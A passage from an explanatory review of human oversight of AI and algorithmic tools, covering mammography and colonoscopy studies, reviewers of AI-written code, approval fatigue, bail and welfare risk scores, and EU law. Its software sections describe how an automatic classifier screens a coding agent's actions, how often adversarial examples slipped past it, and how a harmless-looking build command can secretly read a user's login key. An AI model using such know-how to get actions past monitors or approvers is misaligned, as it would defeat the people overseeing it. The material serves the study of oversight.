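| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also required 44% less reading work. Lund University, which ran the trial, announced "Fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening* because there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (*p* = 0.031), although sensitivity can also rise when screening finds slow-growing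 cancers that would not have caused symptoms for years.

MASAI compared two complete ways of working, so it can't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks on the images. It does show that a programme can remove the second reader from most mammograms without a large increase in missed cancers. This reduction in reading doesn't depend on each radiologist deciding to use the AI, because the score determines how the work is assigned. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said getting started requires little more than connecting the software to existing IT systems.

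A screening programme that uses an AI score to decide which women get a second reader has to watch for software changes. In a comparison of two versions of a commercial model, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and the older one to 87.1%. An update could therefore change which women get a second reader, even if the rule stays the same.

### Radiologists who choose when to use AI

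In PRAIM, a German study, radiologists chose whether to read each mammogram with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Some of its authors are from Vara, which makes the software.

Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could use either the usual software or Vara's viewer. The viewer offered two kinds of help:

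- A "normal" tag marked mammograms that the AI considered clearly unsuspicious. Radiologists saw it in their list before they read the images.
- A "safety net" appeared only if a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the AI considered it highly suspicious. It showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

Eisemann and colleagues placed a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the viewer. The AI group included 56% of the women, and for most of them only one radiologist had used the viewer.

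Letting radiologists choose when to use the AI viewer made the groups hard to compare. Some radiologists read the mammograms with a "normal" tag in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore contained too many easy cases, which lowered the number of cancers radiologists could find in it. The researchers learned of this habit while collecting data and had to change their analysis plan.

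They used a method called overlap weighting. It estimates how likely each mammogram was to end up in the AI group, given the pair of radiologists and whether the AI had tagged it normal. It then gives most weight to mammograms that could easily have gone either way. The adjustment had a large effect:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
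| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled for more tests, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled about as many women. The unadjusted figures suggest a smaller benefit and more recalls. The adjustment is reasonable, but it accounts only for whether the AI had tagged a mammogram normal. Among untagged mammograms, radiologists may still have chosen their software based on how difficult the images looked. Eisemann and colleagues checked for remaining bias with a placebo analysis, which tests for an effect where there should be none. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

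The switching habit is also evidence about voluntary use. Clinicians in Kenya often saved on-demand advice for difficult cases, but some German radiologists used AI for easy cases and switched away from it for suspicious ones, where its safety net could have helped most. The AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, which is useful for examining a suspicious area. Pairs of radiologists also found it easier to discuss a doubtful case when both had marked it in the same software. Because these reasons had little to do with accuracy, better zoom might have increased the use of AI on suspicious mammograms more than a better model would have.

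The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists had to give an opinion first, so the AI could not influence that opinion.

Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the "normal" tags, by contrast, may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a safety-net warning. Among tagged mammograms, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). Trusting the tag too much would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small and the comparison does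 not account for differences between teams. Interval cancers will be a better test, and the researchers planned to count them after two to three years.

The same follow-up should help show how useful the additional detections were. More than half of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Finding more of it could prevent later cancers or lead to unnecessary treatment.

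MASAI and PRAIM used different software in different countries, and only MASAI assigned women at random, so their respective gains of 29% and 17.6% do not show that routing works better than choice. In a separate Swedish study, software replaced one of the two radiologists and detection rose by 4%. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support was associated with a 13.8% higher detection rate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against using a pooled average of such studies because they addressed different questions.

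### Having a polyp detector and switching it on

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Detection software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Researchers usually judge the software by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, and patients whose doctors have higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

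Buying the device does not guarantee that doctors will use it. GI Genius, a widely studied model, works only when the doctor switches it on. A study of the device's availability therefore measures the average effect of having it in the room across all procedures, including those in which it stayed off.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. The organisation gave the devices to 42 randomly selected facilities between October 2022 and February 2023, and the researchers compared these with 97 facilities that did not have them. The table compares this study with two much smaller ones, at Stanford University and at a hospital in Melbourne.

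| Setting | Adenoma detection before or without the device | After or with the device |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans, facilities with the device | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| Veterans, facilities without it | 51.8% | 51.1% (same period) |
| Stanford | 41.8% | 40.1% |
| Melbourne, two doctors who always used it | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Melbourne, four doctors who used it in 50–99% of procedures | 29.0% | 41.9% |
| Melbourne, one doctor who never used it | 23.6% | 14.3% |

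Adenoma detection at Veterans facilities with the device rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to facilities without it. The researchers had no record of when doctors switched it on. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. If doctors used the device in 80% of all procedures, and it changed nothing when it was off, the gain with it on would be about 6.1 points.

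Randomised trials have found a larger gain. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 trials in which detection was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. Non-use alone would explain the drop from a gain of 8 points to 4.9 only if the Veterans doctors had left the device off in almost 40% of procedures. The survey suggests they left it off less often than that, although respondents may have overstated their use or been the keenest doctors. Other differences between trials and ordinary practice probably also matter.

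*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (2023) reports a three-month trial of GI Genius at Stanford, with standard start-up training and no other measures that might change doctors' behaviour. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 14% higher with the device, but the trial was too small to distinguish a useful gain from none, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% lower to 56% higher. The result doesn't contradict the Veterans study, whose finding of 22% higher odds lies well within that range.

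The two organisations nevertheless made opposite decisions. Zhou reports that her unit at Stanford did not continue with the device because of these findings, although it is still discussing the matter. The Veterans Health Administration decided to buy the device for all its facilities, based on its own results and the survey. Nearly 78% of the surveyed doctors liked using it, even though half thought it gave too many false alerts and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. A hospital that bases its decision on a short local trial could easily give up a useful tool or keep one that doesn't help.

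In the Melbourne study, *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026) tried to relate results to actual use. The device was available for all planned procedures from July 2023, and nurses recalled how often each of seven doctors had used it. Detection rates rose among the four doctors who used it in most procedures but not among the two who always used it, whose rates were already very high. Those two did find more adenomas per patient, 2.08 compared with 0.90 before.

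These figures can't show how much use is best. The doctors chose their own level of use, and the nurses may have misremembered. The four partial users performed 393 colonoscopies before the device arrived and only 105 afterwards, so their patients may have changed too. When Rao and colleagues left out colonoscopies done to investigate symptoms or other findings, the rise in this group was only from 47% to 50%, which could be due to chance. The doctor who never used the device performed just 14 procedures in the later period.

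None of these three studies followed patients long enough to count later cancers. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a large analysis of US health records in which the rate of cancers between colonoscopies was almost half the rate under earlier practice. Other improvements in care over the same years could explain some of that difference.

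### Detection without AI after regular use

Doctors who get used to detection software may become worse at finding polyps without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors kept performing some colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

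The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The comparison was not randomised, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. The researchers adjusted for the later patients being slightly younger and more often men, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Doctors found nearly the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and these matter more for cancer risk. Three months is also too short to tell a lasting loss of skill from a temporary lapse in attention.

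If the effect is real, it could make AI look better than it is in some trials. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before a trial, then in 28% with AI and 22% without it during the trial. The trial would report a benefit of 6 points, although the doctor finds no more adenomas with AI than before. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for earlier trials. The effect can't explain the Veterans result, because the comparison facilities had no device to get used to. Any loss of skill in procedures where the Veterans doctors left the device off would already have reduced the measured gain.

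The study drew several published replies. In a letter under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus on other parts of the job. A doctor might search each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole bowel wall. They argue that skill reallocation is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Another reply on the same letters page expresses more concern about trainees, who may learn to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori answered that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis and that clinical trials should test it.

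A later Norwegian trial, also involving Mori, found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
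|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was clearly better or worse after it was removed, once the results were adjusted. Some of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Doctors also gain experience over time, which could hide a loss of skill.

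The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI throughout the later period, while the Norwegian doctors worked without it for the whole last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may occur while doctors regularly use AI and fade after they stop. *Reply to Henry and East* (Okumura et al., 2026) also reports no evidence of lost skill in a long-term study in which doctors worked both with and without AI, though the doctors' growing experience again makes the result harder to interpret.

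Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure detection separately with and without AI and schedule regular practice with the software off. None of these studies tested whether scheduled practice would prevent a loss of skill, and if clinicians practised on real patients, those patients would lose any extra detection the software provides.

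## Mandatory human review in software and public services

Radiologists rejected fewer of the clot detector's findings in its second year, but hospital records could not show whether they had learned that it was reliable or had begun to check less. The same uncertainty arises wherever an organisation requires a person to approve what software proposes, such as when developers review code written by AI, or when judges, job-centre clerks and child-welfare workers see a computer-generated score before deciding a case.

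### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

A *coding agent* is an AI system that can write code, edit files and run commands on its own. It often submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that other developers can examine before adding it to the program. A reviewer can approve the change, request corrections or just comment.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The researchers sorted each person's reviews from earliest to latest and pooled them into ten groups, or deciles.

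| Measure | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the remaining reviews, the person commented without giving a verdict. The share of these reviews fell from 60.9% to 52.0%, so the rise in approvals came more from a drop in comment-only reviews than from a drop in requests for corrections.

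Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, giving everyone equal weight, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%, so a few prolific reviewers do not explain the overall rise. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Meanwhile, the median time between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours.

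### Habituation, better code or a longer queue

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results best. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify the extra approvals. Reviewers may also have approved changes to clear a larger backlog.

Better code is hard to rule out as an explanation, because the four main agents were all updated in 2025 and the study did not measure code quality directly. In indirect checks, Yu and colleagues found that the typical pull request did not get smaller, and that a reviewer's experience predicted approval while the calendar date hardly did. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, which is little data for separating the two effects.

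In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general. But the same divergence would appear if agents had improved and people had not.

The decline in comments is the main evidence for habituation. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a stable approval rate wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues reason that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But comments could also have declined because the code had fewer faults, since even a reviewer who reads every line may have nothing to say about a sound change.

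Counting reviews instead of pull requests also makes the approval rate depend on how many rounds of comments each change needs. If a reviewer comments twice on a change before approving it, one review in three is an approval. If the next change needs only one round of comments, the rate for that change is one in two, even though the reviewer is just as strict.

A backlog explains the longer wait better than it explains the approvals. The 13.5 hours include the time a pull request sat unopened, so they don't show how long reviewers spent reading it. Reviews that came later were barely more likely to be approvals, and the difference could be due to chance. A long queue could still have made reviewers write less.

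The study therefore shows that reviewers approved more and commented less, but not that they missed more faults. A project could test this by planting known faults in a few pull requests, or by comparing how many bugs later turn up in the code each reviewer approved early on and the code they approved later.

Other records suggest that human review of agents' code has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the normal level for human-written changes, about 14%. Habituation could still be occurring, because more changes can get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely. The two studies also cover mostly different months.

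Whether AI agents' code gets more independent review than human-written code also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

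*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The reviewers may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more correction.

### Why users of coding agents stop approving each action

People review a pull request at the end of a task, but an agent can also ask for permission at every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Constant prompts also keep the user from starting a long task and walking away, which is part of the purpose of an agent.

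Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said he would read nothing and ship the code if it worked when he tested it. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

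About three-quarters of users said they checked more carefully when an agent requested permission to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a person may have clicked "allow" out of tiredness or haste, and a system that learned from those clicks would make careless approvals a permanent rule.

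Reading an approval prompt carefully does not always help, because the prompt may not show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary-looking command to build a program, which can secretly read the user's login key if the project includes a malicious component. The prompt shows only the build command, so even an attentive user would probably approve it.

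Many users let the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

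Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Human-factors researchers call the first approach management by consent and the second management by exception.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful supervision than they seem. Users who approve every step can reject a bad one at the prompt, so part of the rise in interruptions replaces those rejections. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, about a third supplied missing information or a correction, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The Decoder is more sceptical, concluding that experienced users don't intervene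 much more often.

The comparison is also between different people. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and people who disliked working this way may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

### A test of users against an automatic check

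In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic acceptance the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. This "auto mode" is a form of routing by risk. A second AI system, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

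Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, so they were willing to disagree on larger decisions.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. During a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured, and the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. Its published totals imply these results:

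| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

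That drop is the clearest sign of habituation in these software studies, because every command was dangerous, so better code can't explain the extra approvals. But the comparison is between people who saw the command at different points, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they used an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. Anthropic sells the product and wants people to let it work for longer. The article also does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the test. These weaknesses probably don't reverse the result for obvious dangers, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large.

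Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic examples designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. The developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the main test. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

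Some users already divide their attention this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks each item when the work affects other teams. Rules that users write in advance may be less reliable. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote their own rules blocked fewer of the actions that overstepped the agent's task than those who reviewed each action themselves or left the review to a model.

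Zhong and colleagues propose moving the review to a point where the user can see more. Their experimental file system holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and lets the user or the agent undo them. It cannot undo a leak of secret information, so the agent also needs permission before opening sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, it required less input from users than the usual prompts, and the agent succeeded just as often. The user still has to examine the final changes, and could start approving those out of habit too.

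### Judges and risk scores in Kentucky

Developers chose to use coding agents, but a legislature can require officials to use a tool. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring a risk assessment in bail decisions. Bail sets the terms on which a defendant can leave jail before trial, and *money bail* requires a payment first. The tool estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, but judges still made the decision.

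Megan Stevenson studied more than one million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. Judges changed how they set bail at first but returned to their previous habits over time. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared.

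Despite the 13-point change, Stevenson found only a small increase in the share of people released before trial by any route. Some of those who no longer had to pay would presumably have paid and left jail anyway. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also rose, so judges who went back to their old practice were not necessarily wrong.

Judges in Kentucky agreed with the tool less often over time, whereas habituation would predict more agreement as they got used to it. One difference from code review is that an inattentive code reviewer can approve the agent's change with a click, while a judge who pays little attention to a score can decide as judges did before the tool existed. In both cases, a legal or technical requirement ensured that the advice reached a person but could not ensure that the person considered it.

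Part of the early effect came from how Kentucky presented the score. Judges already received risk predictions before the June 2011 reform, which added an explicit recommendation against money bail only for defendants with low or moderate scores (Albright, 2024, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). Because the predictions stayed the same, Albright could separate their effect from that of the recommendation.

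Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants covered by the recommendation and for high-risk defendants who were not. She also compared cases just above and below the cut-off, before and after the reform. The recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to set bail without money, an increase of 10 to 15 percentage points across the low and moderate groups. Judges had no new prediction, so a more accurate one cannot explain the increase.

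Albright suggests that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame for bad outcomes. If a judge follows the recommendation and releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. A judge who sets money bail against the recommendation has no such protection if the decision goes wrong. The results fit this explanation, but they do not measure judges' motives directly.

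Judges who handled more cases with Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, so among people with identical scores, Black defendants gained less than white defendants. Requiring all judges to see the recommendation therefore widened the racial gap in their decisions.

Resistance to such tools also occurs outside Kentucky. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) studies judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending. It criticises researchers for assuming without evidence that judges, police officers and government workers rely uncritically on predictions.

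### Clerks in Poland and call workers in Pennsylvania

From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their personal details and answers in an interview. The profile determined what kinds of help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Clerks had little time, some worried about how their supervisors would react, and some considered the software objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

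The low override rate does not measure how many profiles were wrong, since clerks had no reason to change a sound profile they agreed with. It could also understate disagreement, because a clerk who changed an answer before the software ran would leave no override in the record. Still, if even 5% of profiles were wrong, clerks could have corrected at most a fifth of them.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when a fault made some of their software's scores wrong. Call workers at the county's hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced software that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier contact with child welfare, the courts and health services. The score reflects the chance that authorities will later remove the child from home or that someone will report the child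 again.

If a report's predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the software labelled it a "mandatory screen-in", and the county required workers to get a supervisor's approval to override the label and close the report without an investigation. Below 18, workers could decide for themselves.

The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs, partly because database searches had returned zeros when they should have found records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared recalculated scores with those workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

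This is better evidence about review than an agreement rate, because the researchers knew which scores were faulty. Workers' decisions changed noticeably after the county introduced the tool, so they had not simply ignored it. They could also check a score against the caller's report and many of the records behind it. A user who sees only a command in a prompt has much less information for spotting an error.

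However, most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, so the study provides little evidence about how workers would handle large errors. The "correct" score was also just what the same model would have produced with the right inputs. If that score was wrong about a family's risk, agreeing with it would still count as a success. Workers may also have good reasons other than risk to override a score, such as a recent investigation of the same report.

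Reviewers can find errors in one direction easier to resist than errors in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had made mistakes in calculating the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and tended to discount those that were mistakenly high. An audit that tests only one kind of error could therefore make reviewers look much better or worse than they are.

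### What EU law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects on a person or affect the person in a similarly serious way, as a refusal of credit can. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a specific law allows it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

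Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22, which gives organisations a reason to add one who does very little. European data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan.

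Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, public benefits and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

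Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every recommendation. Management by exception could satisfy it if the overseer can, in practice, notice a problem and act in time. The rule is strictest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations therefore need to check the current timetable for their type of system.

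### Green's objection and the case for keeping review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they generally expect people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly. Asking for "meaningful" review does not give a clerk more time, better information or the ability to spot a wrong prediction.

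Green's second objection is that the requirement can legitimise a poor system. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person rather than on the officials who bought the software or the company that built it. Without the promise of human review, the agency might have had to fix the system or stop using it.

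Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why it is suitable for the decision at all and present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it. Under this test, a job centre using profiling software would have to show that its clerks changed the results that were wrong, not just that they were free to change them.

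The Polish figures and the results with coding agents support his doubts about whether people can review effectively. But his argument goes too far if it implies that reviewers never can, because the child-welfare workers resisted faulty scores in ordinary work and Zalando's managers improved some of the prices they overrode. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude from their results that full automation is risky and that people need enough autonomy to depart from a recommendation.

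Review also has purposes that a catch rate doesn't measure. A person who loses a benefit may need an official who can listen to their explanation and has the power to reverse the decision, even if that official rarely spots errors unprompted. Unlike a clerk approving hundreds of profiles, an official hearing an appeal starts with information from the person affected, who often knows exactly what the software got wrong.

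Making disagreement impossible or very difficult does not solve the problem either. The compulsory drug alert did this and delayed treatment for four patients. Removing the reviewer before anything else can catch errors is not a solution either. Anthropic had a classifier to compare with its testers, but a job centre that dropped its clerks' review might have no other check.

Agencies could settle much of the disagreement by slipping a few old cases with deliberately wrong recommendations into the normal workload every few months and recording how many staff correct. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, but they did not test either measure. The planted cases would show whether such changes work.

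## What users say about continuing or stopping

Usage records can show that people have stopped using a tool, but rarely why. Researchers have to ask users, and the answers depend partly on when they ask. In *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons hospital clinicians gave by how long the software had been in place at their hospital. The review covers 67 studies, done between the software's launch and 18 years later. Most used surveys or interviews. Of the 67 studies, 45 were about rule-based software and 13 were about AI.

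### Reasons at different stages

Usefulness and fit with existing work mattered at every stage, while other reasons were more common at particular times. Usefulness, including efficiency and satisfaction, was a reason to use the software in 36 sets of results and a reason against it in 17. Fit with existing work, which includes interruptions and duplicated effort, was more often a reason against use (28 sets) than for it (13).

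| Time since introduction | Sets of results | What clinicians reported |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 33 | Too little guidance, unclear workings, lost time |
| 7–12 months | 12 | Better skills, but also doubts about the data behind the advice, delays in care and new kinds of error |
| 1–2 years | 10 | Continuing problems with workflow and links to other software |
| 2–5 years | 5 | Weighing the advice against their own judgement and rejecting it when the two conflicted |
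| Over 5 years | 10 | Workarounds for the software's limits |

Clinicians mentioned outcomes, such as safer care or a lighter workload, mostly in the first year. Newton and colleagues suggest that people stop noticing a tool's benefits once it becomes routine, but researchers may also have stopped asking about them. Clinicians cited individual factors, such as skill and confidence, more often after six months.

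The stages cover different software in different hospitals, so comparing them doesn't show how any one group's views changed. Only five papers had results from more than one period, and none was designed to study change. A study done after five years can only cover software that the hospital kept. Newton and colleagues had to leave out another 196 papers because those papers didn't include how long the software had been in use.

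### False alarms and measured accuracy

Software can seem much less accurate to its users than it does in a test. The US Veterans Health Administration's remote radiology service introduced software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) reports that the software was right on 91.7% of scans. It flagged 1,192 of the 1,576 scans in which radiologists reported a bleed (75.6%), but also 4,464 scans in which they reported none.

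Only 21.1% of the software's flags were correct. As with drug warnings, the main reason is that the danger was rare, with a bleed on 2.7% of the scans. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because software that never flagged anything would have been right on 97.3% of the scans.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists in a national teleradiology practice who had access to the same software.

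| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
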